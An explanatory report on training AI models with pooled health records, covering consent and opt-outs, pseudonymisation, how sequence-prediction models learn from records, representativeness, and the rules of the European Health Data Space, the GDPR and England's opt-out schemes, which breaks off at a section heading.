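# Training AI on Pooled Health Data: Who Is Included, Who Consents, and Whether Data Rules Shape Model Values

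## What secondary use of health data is, and what a model learns from it

Secondary use of health data means using health records for anything other than the care of the patient they describe, such as research, planning or training AI models. Doctors, nurses and laboratories write the records to treat that patient, which is primary use. Many health systems now collect records in large pools and let researchers and companies train models on them without asking each patient first, though patients usually have a right to refuse. The European Union has passed a law that takes this approach, creating the European Health Data Space.

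Ana, an invented patient aged 58, sees her family doctor because she is always tired. The doctor orders a blood test for haemoglobin A1c, a measure of average blood sugar over the past two or three months, and uses the result to diagnose type 2 diabetes. This is primary use of her data. Two years later, a university team uses the same result, along with several million others, to train a model that predicts complications of diabetes. This is secondary use, because the data now serves a different purpose.

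*Regulation (EU) 2025/327* (2025), which sets up the European Health Data Space, extends primary use slightly beyond the consulting room to include related social, administrative and reimbursement services. The insurer's use of Ana's data to pay for her test is therefore still primary use. Secondary use means using data for purposes listed in the law, other than the purpose for which it was first collected.

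### Pooling, and what silence means

Pooling records means combining those of many hospitals and clinics into one collection, ideally with each person's records joined into a single history. Cosmos, a collection run by the American records-software company Epic, held de-identified records of more than 300 million patients from 310 health systems in August 2025, according to *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (Waxler, Blazek and colleagues, 2025). If Ana had her blood test in one city and an emergency admission in another, Cosmos would join the two records, as long as both hospitals contribute. Only health systems that contribute data can use Cosmos.

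Patients can have a say in such a pool in two main ways. Under opt-in, a record goes in only if the person agrees. UK Biobank, which has about half a million volunteers, works this way, and *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (Shmatko, Jung and colleagues, 2025) used its data to train a model of disease histories. Under opt-out, a record goes in unless the person refuses, so people who never respond are included. England has a National Data Opt-Out, and the NHS page *Make your choice about sharing data from your health records* tells patients that they can refuse any use beyond their direct care, unless an exemption applies, and can change their minds at any time. The East of England Ambulance Service's *National Opt Out* explains that patients who are content need do nothing, and that those who refuse still have their information used for their own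 treatment.

The reach of an opt-out therefore depends on what the authorities count as secondary use. The NHS does not apply its opt-out to the Federated Data Platform, a system for handling patient data across the health service, because it says the platform processes data for direct care. A patient who thinks of the platform as planning software may well disagree, but she cannot use the opt-out to keep her data out of it.

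### Pseudonymised and anonymous data

Patients' names are normally removed from health records before researchers receive them. The legal effect of removing them depends on whether anyone could match the names to the records again.

Pseudonymised data are records in which codes replace names and other identifiers, but someone with extra information, such as a lookup table, could still identify the person. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, gives an example in *Pseudonymisation when and how to apply it* (2025). A data centre collects hospital records about people in a long-term research project and links them to information on hazards at work. Research groups receive only coded records, inside a secure system, and a separate trust centre holds the means of matching codes to people. If a study uncovers a serious risk to a participant,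 the trust centre reverses the coding and the hospital contacts that person. Because the coding is deliberately reversible, the records remain personal data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law.

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data, meaning data from which nobody can identify a person by means reasonably likely to be used. A published count of women in their fifties with diabetes in Ana's region would normally be anonymous. According to the EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, which the board put out for consultation in July 2026, the likelihood of identification must be insignificant in practice but need not be zero.

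The line between personal and anonymous data has become less clear. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that pseudonymised data are not automatically personal data for every recipient, as Joshi, Brookes and Young (2026) explain in *The EDPB's draft anonymization guidelines*. The same file can therefore be personal data for one organisation and anonymous for another. In the EDPB's own example, a hospital sends an independent research institute excerpts from patient records that do not, on their own, reveal who the patients are. Whether the excerpts are personal data for the institute depends on whether the institute itself could identify the patients. If the institute were working on the hospital's instructions, the hospital's knowledge would count instead, and the institute would have to treat the excerpts as personal data.

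Detailed medical histories are hard to make anonymous under any interpretation. The EDPB proposes testing whether a record is unique in the dataset, whether someone could link it to information held elsewhere, and whether someone could infer something specific about an individual from it. A record that fails one of these tests is not necessarily personal data, but it needs a closer look. The more details a record holds, the more likely it is to be unique. Thousands of women share Ana's diagnosis, but probably none of them has the same dates, results and prescriptions in the same order. One kind of AI model learns from that order.

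### How a prediction model reads a record

A prediction model takes a patient's coded history and estimates what will come next. In the version that has drawn most interest lately, the developers turn the history into a sequence of tokens, which are entries in a fixed list of possible events. Waxler and colleagues did this for Comet, a family of models they trained on Cosmos with a list of 7,105 tokens. Each sequence opens with the patient's sex, race, age band and the period in which the record starts. After that the events follow in order of date. With the codes simplified and the result bands invented, Ana's history would look roughly like this:

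| What happened | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Ana sees her family doctor about tiredness | start of office visit; family medicine; fatigue |
| A blood test shows an A1c of 8.1 percent | A1c test; ninth of ten result bands |
| Two weeks later the doctor records type 2 diabetes | time gap; E11; 9 |
| The doctor prescribes metformin, a common diabetes drug | A10; BA; 02 |
| Four months later her A1c is 7.0 percent | gap of 3–6 months; A1c test; seventh of ten result bands |
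| Fourteen months after that she goes to an emergency department with chest pain | two gaps of six months; start of emergency visit; emergency medicine; pain; chest |

In training, the model receives the sequence up to some point and gives every token on the list a probability of coming next. An algorithm then adjusts the model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that the token that did come next would have had a higher probability. For a patient with events 1 to n, the quantity the algorithm tries to make small is

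loss = −Σ log P(event j | events 1 to j−1).

If the model gives the first part of the metformin code a probability of 5 percent, that step adds about 3.0 to the loss. At 50 percent, it adds about 0.7. The algorithm repeats this over a very large number of patients, producing a detailed estimate of which entries tend to follow others in medical records.

To forecast Ana's health, the software gives the model her history and has it draw a next event at random according to its probabilities, then another, until it has simulated, say, a year. It repeats this many times. *Efficient Generative Prediction for EHR Foundation Models* (2026) describes the procedure as a standard workflow. Suppose 12 of 100 simulated years contain a heart attack and 8 others break off early without one. Waxler and colleagues exclude such unfinished runs, so the estimate is 12 out of 92, or 13 percent.

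A simpler design predicts a single outcome, such as whether a patient returns to hospital within 30 days. The developer counts how often each code appears in a record, ignores the order, and fits a formula to past patients whose outcome is known. In either design, the developer chooses what to train the model to predict, which is called the training target. Shmatko and colleagues, for example, gave their model information on smoking, alcohol and body mass but deliberately did not train it to predict any of these.

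The training target is always something in the record, which is an incomplete account of the patient. Ana may have stopped taking her tablets because they made her sick, but Comet's developers used prescriptions and left out doctors' notes, so their model would not learn this. Coding the record also loses detail. The fourteen months before her chest pain become two gaps of six, and a small change in A1c disappears if both results fall in the same band. *Representation Before Training* (2026) points out that information lost at this stage cannot be recovered later. The remaining data is largely a history of what doctors did. For that reason, Kraljevic, Bean and colleagues (2022) warned that *Foresight*, an early model of this type, reflected historical common practice, which may not match current guidelines, and that clinicians should not base decisions on it in its existing form.

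### Representativeness

How well a prediction model works for people like Ana depends partly on whether its data includes people like her. Representativeness is how closely the people in a dataset match the people on whom the model will be used, so the same dataset can be representative for one use and not for another.

Comet's developers, for example, kept only patients who were at least 18 at the start of 2012 and had two face-to-face visits within two years of each other. They had good reasons, since a model learns little from a sparse record and children's care follows a different pattern. These and a few smaller filters left 118 million of the 300 million patients. The training data probably represent middle-aged adults in regular care well. They are a poor match for someone who sees a doctor once in ten years, and they exclude anyone now in their twenties. Adding more records chosen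 by the same rules would still leave out the same people.

### Language models

Developers train a language model, the technology behind chatbots, to predict the next word or part of a word in an enormous body of mostly public text. They then train it to answer questions and follow instructions. Some also fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen dataset. For medical uses, that dataset might contain clinical notes or examination questions. Developers usually use patients' records only at this late stage, if at all.

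The two kinds of model are easy to confuse because they can share an architecture. Comet has the same architecture as Qwen2, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, but its developers started from random weights, so nothing Qwen2 had learned from text carried over. Because Comet takes in and produces codes, Ana could not ask it whether to stop taking metformin, as she could a chatbot.

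### Three senses of a model's values

When people say that a model has values, they may mean its training target. Suppose a clinic wants a list of diabetic patients for a nurse to telephone. One patient, Ana, avoids the doctor because she cannot take time off work. If the developers train a model to predict next year's costs, her predicted costs will be low and she will drop down the list. If they train it on the same records to predict complications, she may well move up. Neither model has desires, but each ranks some patients above others because of what someone chose to predict.

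They may also mean which patients a model is allowed to fail more often. Imagine 1,000 patients who will go on to develop eye disease, 900 from a majority group and 100 from a minority. One model misses 5 percent of the majority and 30 percent of the minority, or 45 plus 30, for a total of 75 people. Another misses 8 percent of each group, or 80 people. A developer who goes by the total will choose the first model, and so accept that it misses minority patients six times as often as majority patients. Arithmetic cannot settle whether equal miss rates justify five more missed cases, and developers cannot see that they face this choice unless someone reports the errors by group. Waxler and colleagues evaluated Comet on patients as a whole and left subgroups to later work.

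The remaining sense, which applies only to language models, is how a model behaves in conversation. If Ana tells a chatbot that metformin makes her ill and that she plans to stop taking it, the chatbot might urge her to continue, describe the alternatives, send her to her doctor or agree with her. Each reply gives a different weight to her health and her right to decide. Alignment is the effort to make an AI system act the way the people responsible for it, or affected by it, intend.

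These senses need to be kept separate because pooled records mostly train prediction models, while most experiments on changing a model's values use language models. A result about how a chatbot talks may be no guide to whom a risk score overlooks.

Disputes over pooled health data come down to three questions. The first is who is in the data, which depends on who sees a doctor, whose records the pool includes, and who refuses. The second is who had a say, and whether an opt-out that most people never notice counts as having a say. The third is whether data rules can change a model's values, in any of the senses above, or only govern how the records reach the developer.

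## How the European Health Data Space moves records into training

In the EU, whose records are in the data and who has a say will soon depend largely on the chapter of Regulation 2025/327 that governs secondary use of health data. The chapter applies from 26 March 2029, so no record has gone through the process yet. Suppose that by then Ana lives in an EU country, the emergency department she visited with chest pain belongs to a large public hospital, and a company wants to train a model to predict heart attacks in people with diabetes.

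Under the regulation, Ana's record stays at the hospital until a health data access body, the public authority that decides who may use health data and for what, approves a project that needs it. The body will then ask the hospital for the data and put together a separate pool for that project. Epic keeps Cosmos as a standing collection, but the regulation creates no central store of European records. If no approved project needs Ana's record, it stays at the hospital even if she wants to share it.

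### What the hospital must offer

The hospital is a health data holder because it provides care and is responsible for its patients' records under data protection law. The firm that supplies its records software is not a holder, since it only processes the data on the hospital's behalf. Holders must offer electronic data of any age but need not scan paper files, so patients whose records are only on paper are left out at this stage. These interpretations come from *Frequently Asked Questions on the European Health Data Space*, last updated in March 2026 by DG SANTE, the European Commission's health department. The department presents its answers as preliminary views, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively.

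Article 51 lists 17 categories of data that holders must make available, and they start on two dates.

| From | What holders must offer |
|---|---|
| 26 March 2029 | Electronic health records; claims, reimbursements and dispensed medicines; population health registries; disease and death registries; registries of medicines and devices; readings from medical devices; other device data; data from wellness apps; health data from biobanks; data on pathogens; aggregate figures on healthcare needs, resources and spending; the status and specialisation of the professionals who treated a patient |
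| 26 March 2031 | Genetic data; other molecular data, such as data on proteins; clinical trials; research cohorts and health surveys, once the researchers have published first results; social, environmental and behavioural factors that affect health |

Ana's emergency visit belongs to the first category. Her metformin probably falls into two, because the prescription is in her record and the reimbursement is administrative data. Countries may add their own categories and impose stricter safeguards on genetic and other molecular data, and on data from wellness apps and biobanks.

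The later start for social factors could make it harder to check a model for unequal errors. Between 2029 and 2031, a developer comparing richer and poorer patients may find that no holder is yet required to supply data on income or education. DG SANTE does not expect the category to cover detailed socioeconomic data collected outside healthcare, even after 2031.

The hospital must also describe its datasets to the access body, which publishes the descriptions in a national catalogue, and check those descriptions at least once a year. A dataset may carry a quality label covering, among other things, which population it includes and, where applicable, how well it represents that population. The label is compulsory only where public money paid for collecting the data. In DG SANTE's view, public money for treating patients does not count, because the hospital keeps records only as a by-product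 of treatment. On that reading, the label is voluntary for ordinary hospital records, even though it is the law's most direct check on representativeness.

### Providers too small to count

Ana's diabetes records began with her family doctor, who may not have to share any data. Article 50 exempts natural persons and microenterprises, which are firms with fewer than ten staff and a yearly turnover or balance sheet of no more than €2 million. A practice with two doctors, a nurse and a receptionist could easily qualify. A country can remove the exemption in its own law, but must tell the Commission by 26 March 2029 if it does.

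If Ana's country keeps the exemption, the practice's notes on her tiredness, her diagnosis and her first A1c result may all stay out of the pool. The earliest record of her in the training data would then come from the emergency department. Other records about her may still enter the pool, because the exemption covers the practice, not the patient. A large laboratory that analysed her blood is also a data holder, and so is the insurer that paid for her tablets.

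The exemption will therefore leave many people with incomplete records and remove only some people entirely. If the company then filtered out patients with too few visits, as Comet's developers did, it would also drop Ana, because her record would show only one emergency visit, even though she had seen her family doctor regularly and had never refused anything.

### What the company may use the data for

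Article 53 allows access for six purposes. Only public bodies, and those working on their behalf, may use the data to protect public health, make policy or compile official statistics. Anyone may apply for access for teaching, scientific research, or improving care with data from other patients.

Article 53(1)(e)(ii) treats the training, testing and evaluation of algorithms as scientific research, so these projects must meet the conditions on research. They must relate to health or care and aim to benefit end-users such as patients and health professionals. They must also either contribute to public health or health technology assessment, or ensure high standards of quality and safety in healthcare, medicines or devices. DG SANTE reads "research" broadly, so a start-up or a large company training a commercial product can qualify, as a university can.

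The heart-attack model should pass easily. A language model fine-tuned on hospital notes to help doctors write discharge letters probably would too. A company that wanted the same notes to make a general-purpose chatbot more fluent would find it much harder to show a healthcare purpose.

Article 54 then prohibits certain uses of the data:

- decisions that harm a person or a group on the basis of their health data, if the decisions have legal, social or economic effects or affect people to a similar degree;
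- decisions about job offers, and worse terms for goods, services, insurance or credit;
- advertising and marketing;
- developing products that may harm people, such as tobacco, alcohol, weapons or anything that creates addiction;
- activities that conflict with a country's own ethical rules.

A company that breaks these prohibitions risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The access body can also revoke the company's permission and exclude it from European health data for up to five years.

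These bans concern what a user does with the data and barely restrict the choice of training target. In the clinic phone list example, developers could present either the cost model or the complications model as an improvement in care. If the clinic used the cost model and Ana did not get a call as a result, she might argue that this was a decision to her detriment. But the clinic would be applying the model to its own current record of her, not to data obtained for secondary use, and it is far from clear that Article 54 covers this.

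### The permit

To get the data, the company needs a data permit, which allows a named user to process certain data for a stated purpose and time. Its application has to name the people who will see the data, describe the data and the safeguards, and explain the expected benefit. Under Article 68 the access body checks that:

- the purpose is one that Article 53 allows;
- the data are necessary, adequate and proportionate for it;
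- the processing has a legal basis under the GDPR, and anonymous data would not be enough if the company asks for pseudonymised data;
- the applicant has suitable qualifications and expertise;
- its safeguards against misuse are sufficient;
- any ethical assessment that national law requires complies with that law;
- the applicant has given the justification that national law demands, if it wants the data of people who have opted out;
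- it meets the chapter's other requirements.

The body must also weigh risks to national security and public order. If the application meets the conditions and the risks are under control, the body must grant the permit. It cannot refuse merely because it thinks patients would dislike the project. But it must refuse if access would put trade secrets or intellectual property at serious risk and no safeguard would help. This gives device makers and drug companies a way to keep some data out, which patients do not have.

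Once the company's application is complete, the access body has three months to decide on it. The hospital then has three months to deliver the data, and the body has two more to prepare them, for a total of eight months. The body may extend its own decision deadline and the hospital's by three months each, which brings the total to fourteen, and it may set a longer period for preparation. A hospital that delivers late risks a penalty for each day of delay. Public health authorities can use a faster procedure, with a decision in two months, or three at most.

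A permit lasts as long as the purpose requires, up to ten years, and the health data access body may extend it once by up to ten more. The data must be deleted from the user's working environment within six months of the permit's expiry. According to DG SANTE, only public bodies can get permits that include regular updates. Private users get a fixed extract, so a company that wants newer records has to apply again.

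Training a model on patients' histories in chronological order will usually require pseudonymised data, because long histories are hard to make anonymous. The hospital may remove obvious identifiers before sending the data. If the company wants to link Ana's emergency visit to her treatment at another hospital, both hospitals may have to send an identifier, such as a scrambled insurance number, so that the access body can match the records. From the match, the company learns only that the two records belong to the same person. The access body or another trusted organisation keeps the key that links pseudonyms to patients.

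The access body must publish each permit within 30 working days, including the user and the purpose, and later publish the project's results. Ana can look these up, but nobody has to tell her that her record was in a particular dataset.

### Inside the secure processing environment

Article 73 allows access to the records only in a secure processing environment, a controlled computer system that the access body or another approved organisation provides, so the company never receives a copy. Only people named in the permit can log in, each under an individual identity, and they see only the data it covers. The system logs what they do, and the operators must keep the access logs for at least a year. A developer can bring in its own datasets if it described them in the application, and it must state in advance what tools and computing power the work needs.

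Users may download only non-personal data, and the access body reviews each download to check this. A table of average error rates should pass. Trained model weights are harder to judge, because the decision depends on whether anyone could recover personal data from them.

Some duties continue after the analysis. The company must publish its results within 18 months of finishing, using only anonymous data, though the access body can allow more time. It must not try to identify anyone. If it finds something significant about a patient's health, it must tell the access body, which tells the hospital. The hospital then informs the patient or her doctor as national law provides. A patient may ask not to be told about such findings.

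### If Ana says no

Article 71 gives everyone the right to opt out of secondary use under the regulation. Ana may do so at any time, without giving a reason, and change her mind later. Every country must offer an accessible and easily understandable way to refuse. Her refusal does not depend on anyone's assessment of her case, unlike an objection under the GDPR, which usually has to rest on a person's particular situation and which an organisation can sometimes override if it has strong reasons. The right to opt out has four limits.

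Opting out affects only permits approved afterward. If an access body approves the company's permit on Monday and Ana opts out on Tuesday, her record stays in that dataset for the life of the permit, which could be ten years, or apparently twenty with an extension. DG SANTE argues that removing her data partway through would change the results of the same analysis and leave nobody able to check the original calculation. That is a good reason to preserve a dataset for verification, but a weaker reason to let the company keep training new versions of its model on her record for years.

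The opt-out also depends on someone being able to identify Ana's record. Article 71 protects her where her data "can be identified in a dataset", and a holder that no longer needs to know who its patients are does not have to collect extra information just to honour a refusal. A research group that holds coded records and cannot match the codes to the list of people who opted out may pass on Ana's record with the rest. The access body may have more information and, if it recognises her, will remove her record before the company sees it. If it cannot identify her either, DG SANTE accepts that her data will go into the secure environment.

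Under Article 71(4), national law can allow access to the data of people who have opted out if several conditions are all met. The applicant must be a public or EU body with a public health mandate, or another organisation that carries out public health tasks or works for a public authority. It must need the data for one of the three purposes open only to public bodies, or for scientific research that serves important reasons of public interest. It must also be unable to get the data in time by other means, and it must justify the request. This route might be open to a contractor building a model for a health ministry, but not to a company training a commercial model on its own account.

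The refusal applies only under this regulation. A cancer registry that shares data under a separate national law can continue to do so, and researchers may still use hospital records under the research exemptions in the GDPR and national law. The refusal also does not cover a dataset that the hospital anonymized for another reason.

### How countries might run the opt-out

The regulation leaves most of the practical arrangements to each country. Misek, Bencze and colleagues (2026) wrote the fullest advice so far, *Guideline for Health Data Access Bodies on implementing opt-out*, for TEHDAS2, an EU-funded project in which national authorities and research institutes prepare for the new system. The guideline is not binding and does not represent the Commission's position.

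Countries may offer finer choices than a single yes or no. Ana might refuse the use of her genetic data but allow the rest, permit research but not product development, or exclude a particular hospital. Misek and colleagues advise offering only a few meaningful levels, because too many options would confuse people and make the data harder to combine across borders.

An opt-out applies only in the country where the patient made it. If Ana has opted out at home and breaks her leg on holiday in another EU country, the hospital there can still make its record of her available unless she opts out in that country too. People who live near a border or work in several countries are the most likely to have records in more than one country, and so the most likely to believe wrongly that one opt-out covers them all.

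Under the guideline, an opt-out takes effect once it is in the system that stores people's choices, so a paper form that hasn't been entered yet offers no protection against a permit approved in the meantime. If Ana later withdraws her refusal, new projects may use everything in her record, including what her doctors wrote while the refusal was in force. When parents opt out for a child, the choice stands after the child grows up unless she changes it. The guideline suggests that countries write to young people when the decision becomes theirs.

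Misek and colleagues warn that widespread refusal could bias the data and slow research on rare diseases and cancer, and they want access bodies to explain this to patients. They also want the information to be neutral and not to present opting out as undesirable. These aims are in some tension, because an official who stresses the damage from refusals will find it hard to be neutral. The guideline offers little help beyond keeping campaigns about the benefits separate from the page where people make their choice.

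### Where people drop out

Ana could be missing from the company's training data for several unrelated reasons, and an opt-out is only one of them.

| Stage | How a person drops out | What might bring them back |
|---|---|---|
| Care | She never sees a doctor, so there is no record | Nothing in the regulation |
| Recording | Her history exists only on paper | The provider scans it, though it has no duty to |
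| Provider | She sees only practitioners or firms that Article 50 exempts | National law that removes the exemption; records at a laboratory, hospital or insurer |
| Type of data | Her data belong to a category that starts only in 2031 | The later start date |
| Opt-out | She refuses before the access body approves the permit | She changes her mind; a national override for certain public tasks |
| Request | Nobody applies for the dataset, or the permit covers other hospitals, years or conditions | A new application |
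| Permit | The access body refuses, for instance to protect a trade secret | A revised application |
| Preparation | The developer's own filters exclude her | A different study design |

Authorities will be able to count the people who opt out if they keep a central register, but most other losses go unrecorded, such as patients who never sought care and datasets that nobody requested. Developers' choice of datasets could matter a great deal, since they will naturally prefer large hospitals with tidy, well-described data. Records from other hospitals may go unused even though the law requires those hospitals to offer them.

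### The timetable and the state of play

The regulation entered into force in March 2025, and most of the work since then has been preparation. By 26 March 2027, each country must tell the Commission which access bodies it has chosen, and the Commission must adopt detailed rules on application forms and permits, secure processing environments, dataset descriptions, the quality label and HealthData@EU, the network that will carry applications between countries. A company that wants records from five countries will be able to file one application through that network, and each country's access body will make its own decision.

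The rules for this network were still in draft in the autumn of 2026. The Commission published its proposal on 1 September and took comments until 29 September, according to Europalov's *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) …/… om HealthData@EU* (2026), an entry in a Norwegian database of EU legislation. The draft covers the network's technical framework and a tool that access bodies will use to inform one another about enforcement, so that a company excluded in one country cannot apply unnoticed in another.

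*EU sets digital ID rules for cross-border health data exchange* (Macdonald, 2026) reported in September that the EU had settled how patients and health professionals will identify themselves, from 2027, on the network for treatment abroad. *Un paso más hacia la historia clínica única* (Redacción Médica, 2026) reported that a Commission measure on how countries will share clinical data followed in late November. The measure is meant to let people download their medical information free of charge in a standard form. Both steps concern primary use, and neither gives developers access to any data. But records in a common format should be easier to combine, which will help an access body that joins files from several hospitals.

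Secondary use starts on 26 March 2029, when companies can apply for most categories of data and the right to opt out takes effect. Misek and colleagues suggest that countries could open the opt-out earlier, for example a month before the access bodies take their first applications. That would give people time to decide before the bodies can approve any permits, since opting out would not affect permits already approved.

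The remaining categories follow in March 2031. By March 2033 the Commission must report on how people have used the opt-out and how it has affected public health, research and fundamental rights. A ten-year permit issued in 2029 would still have six years left at that point. A broader evaluation is due by March 2035. From that date, countries outside the EU can join HealthData@EU if they offer European users access on equivalent terms.

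## Research exemptions and opt-outs under other laws

Developers will still be able to obtain health records under the GDPR and national research laws, alongside the European Health Data Space. England and the United States have their own rules, under which developers already obtain records for training.

### The GDPR's ban and its research exemption

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing health data, with some exceptions. The best known is the patient's explicit consent. Another, the research exemption in Article 9(2)(j), permits processing that is necessary for scientific research, provided that an EU or national law allows it, keeps it proportionate to the aim and sets specific safeguards for the people concerned.

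A company therefore needs a law, usually a national one, that covers its project, and cannot just declare the project research. Where no such law exists, the company can ask patients for explicit consent instead, according to the EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026), a draft that the board put out for consultation in April. That consent may be broad, covering an area of research such as diabetes rather than one named study, if the researchers add safeguards to make up for the vagueness.

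The company also needs a legal basis under Article 6, which applies to all personal data. For research, this may be a task in the public interest or the company's legitimate interest, and commercial projects can qualify. The company has to satisfy both articles, so a basis that is enough for shopping data is not enough by itself for Ana's blood tests.

Article 89 makes the exemption conditional on safeguards. Researchers must use anonymous data if it is sufficient for their research, and pseudonymised data if it is not. They may use directly identifying records only where strictly necessary. The EDPB adds that some projects will also need ethical oversight or a secure processing environment.

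Researchers who meet these conditions get some freedoms that other users of data lack. The law presumes that research is compatible with the purpose for which the hospital collected the data, so nobody has to show that Ana could have expected it when she gave blood. Researchers may also keep the data longer, refuse to erase her record if erasing it would seriously impair the research, and reject her objection if the processing is necessary for a task in the public interest.

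Training a model does not automatically count as research under the GDPR. The EDPB has proposed six factors for deciding whether a project qualifies: a methodical approach, ethical standards, results that others can check, independent and qualified researchers, the aim of adding to society's knowledge and wellbeing, and the potential to contribute something new. A project with all six would be presumed to be research, and any other would have to show why it qualifies.

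If the company that wants to predict heart attacks writes a protocol, gets ethical approval and publishes the model's error rates, its profit motive would not count against it. If it kept its methods and errors secret, it would struggle to meet the requirement that others can check the results. In the EDPB's examples, a start-up that studies bias in generative AI with a university qualifies, and a retailer that analyses its customers for marketing does not. The European Health Data Space is more permissive, since it treats training algorithms for health or care as research.

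### Consent first in the Netherlands

Article 9(4) of the GDPR lets each country add its own conditions on the use of health data. In some countries, as de Man, Wieland-Jorna and colleagues (2023) explain in *Opt-In and Opt-Out Consent Procedures*, it may be enough that the research is in the public interest. In the Netherlands it is not. The Dutch code of conduct for health research makes consent, which the care provider asks for, the first basis for releasing patients' records to researchers, even in pseudonymised form. Researchers can do without it in three situations:

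- asking would be unreasonable or too great a burden for the patient, for instance because she is terminally ill;
- nobody could reasonably expect the care provider to ask, for instance because the group is so large;
- asking would bring a low or selective response that the researchers cannot correct for.

Even then, the research must be in the public interest, and the researchers must protect the data and exclude the records of patients who have objected. In these situations, patients can opt out, but researchers don't need their consent first.

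The last of them makes consent bias a legal reason for not asking. Consent bias is the distortion that arises because people who agree differ from those who do not. How serious it is depends partly on whether researchers can correct it. Suppose a hospital asks 10,000 people with diabetes and 4,000 agree, most of them over 60. The hospital knows everyone's age, so a statistician can give the younger patients' records more weight. But if the people who agreed are also the ones who take their tablets, and nobody recorded who does, weighting cannot correct for that difference.

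Researchers have to make this judgement before they ask anyone, and a pessimistic one saves them a lot of work. A developer who needs several hundred thousand medical histories could probably rely on the size of the group anyway. The Dutch rule may therefore protect consent better in small studies than in the large projects that train AI models.

The differences between countries also affect who is included in a European dataset. A developer that combines records from several countries will probably get nearly everyone from those that accept public interest as a sufficient reason to use records, and a smaller, self-selected group from those that require consent.

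### Proposed changes to the EU's definitions

The GDPR covers only personal data, and the exemption covers only scientific research, so the reach of these rules depends on how those two terms are defined. In November 2025 the Commission proposed changing both definitions in the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws.

Neither change has passed. The Council, where member states' governments vote on EU laws, agreed its position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The European Parliament expects to settle its own in February (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026), and only then can the two negotiate. Science Europe, an association of research organisations, addressed its *Position Statement Digital Omnibus* of 27 November to those upcoming negotiations.

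The Commission wants the GDPR to state that information is not personal for an organisation that cannot realistically identify the person, even if someone else can. If only the hospital can match a developer's coded records to names, this change could put the records outside the GDPR for that developer. The developer would then need no exemption, and Ana could not object to how it used them.

The Council decided to keep the existing definition and add rules on pseudonymisation instead, as White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. A June draft, the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), suggests that under these rules pseudonymisation could, depending on the circumstances, make a person unidentifiable for a recipient. If the recipient then passed the data to someone who might be able to identify the person,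 both the transfer and the later use would count as processing personal data. Rudl therefore describes the definition as unchanged only on the surface. The practical difference may be modest, because the Court of Justice took a similar view of coded data in September 2025.

The Commission and the Council disagree more about research. The Commission's definition includes technological development and allows research to have a commercial aim. The Council's June draft is narrower. It would require research to be autonomous and independent, follow a systematic method, meet ethical standards and produce results that others can verify, though it would still let companies profit from those results.

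In Parliament, the two lead members on the file have proposed opposing definitions of scientific research (Wyber, 2026, *What Counts as Scientific Research?*). Aura Salla follows the OECD's template for research and development, while Marina Kaljurand would confine research to autonomous work in the public interest. Some amendments confirm that training an AI system can be research, but others, from the far left and the far right, would exclude it. Wyber, who writes for a group that represents researchers and libraries, thinks a clear definition would be better than leaving the boundary to regulators and courts.

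If the exclusion passed, the company's work on the heart-attack model could count as research under the European Health Data Space but not under the GDPR. It is hard to say which classification an access body would use when checking whether the company had a legal basis for processing the data.

Two other proposals about AI would give these developers only limited help. One would let companies train on personal data when they have a legitimate interest in doing so, but health data would still need an exception under Article 9. The other would create such an exception for sensitive data that enter a training set by accident and cannot reasonably be removed by the developer. This would help the makers of language models, whose web text contains many remarks about people's illnesses. Under the Council of the EU's draft, the exception does not apply where the sensitive data are necessary for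 the purpose, so a developer who trains a prediction model on hospital records could not use it.

A less noticed change in the draft might matter more to patients. When a hospital reuses its own records for research, it would be excused from informing each patient if this were impossible or took disproportionate effort. It would have to publish the information instead, and patients who never saw it would not know there was research to object to.

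### England's two opt-outs

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR, including a research exemption, in its own law after leaving the EU. In England, the duty of confidentiality, which the courts developed, also protects patients. A family doctor may not give researchers a record that identifies a patient unless the patient agrees, the law requires or permits it, or an overriding public interest justifies it.

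Asking everyone for consent is impractical in a study of a million people, so Parliament lets researchers apply for approval to use confidential records without it, under the Health Service (Control of Patient Information) Regulations 2002. Ana's two opt-outs limit what doctors and health bodies can do without asking her.

Ana registers a type 1 opt-out with her GP practice. It stops the practice from sharing information that identifies her for any purpose other than her own care, apart from a few exceptions such as a legal duty to disclose. The opt-out applies before the data leaves the practice, so later users never receive it. But it covers only the GP's records, so if she goes to a hospital in Leeds with chest pain, it doesn't affect the hospital's record of her visit.

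The National Data Opt-Out applies to confidential patient information from the health service and adult social care when organisations want to use it for research or planning. Patients can opt out in the NHS App, by phone or by post. According to NHS England's *National Data Opt-Out*, the health service records the choice against the patient's NHS number, and it remains in force unless the patient changes it, including after death.

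*Approval standards and guidelines*, updated in August 2025, describes how the UK Health Security Agency, which handles data on infectious diseases, applies the opt-out. Staff send a list of the NHS numbers in a dataset to a central service, which removes people who have opted out and returns the rest. The agency must release the data within 20 days or check again, and it repeats the check if it plans further releases. If Ana opts out after the first release, her record should be missing from the next, but under an approved European permit it would stay in the data.

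The National Data Opt-Out does not apply when:

- Ana has agreed to the particular use, for example by joining a study;
- health professionals use the data for her own care;
- the health secretary has granted the project an exemption;
- the authorities need the data to control the spread of an infectious disease;
- the organisation has removed identifying details to the standard of the Information Commissioner's Office, the privacy regulator;
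- the data belong to the National Disease Registration Service, which records cancers, rare diseases and congenital anomalies and has a separate opt-out.

For AI training, the exception for data with identifying details removed is probably the most important, because a developer rarely needs to know who the patients are. A type 1 opt-out does not cover this case, since it concerns identifiable information leaving the GP practice. Ana could register both opt-outs and still have her hospital visit in a training set.

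Opt-outs can also fail when records collected for care are reused later. medConfidential's *The new Health Data Research Service could be good* (March 2026) alleges that this happens in London's secure data environment, which holds the records of almost every patient in the city. According to the campaign group, the environment takes in GP records for direct care, when the opt-outs do not apply, and then sells researchers access to them without applying the opt-outs. The group also says the Information Commissioner's Office is struggling to work out who is liable. The paper is polemical and gives only one side, but the loophole is plausible because a type 1 opt-out blocks data only as they leave the practice, and the National Data Opt-Out works only if someone checks it again before the data go to a new use.

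### The Health Data Research Service

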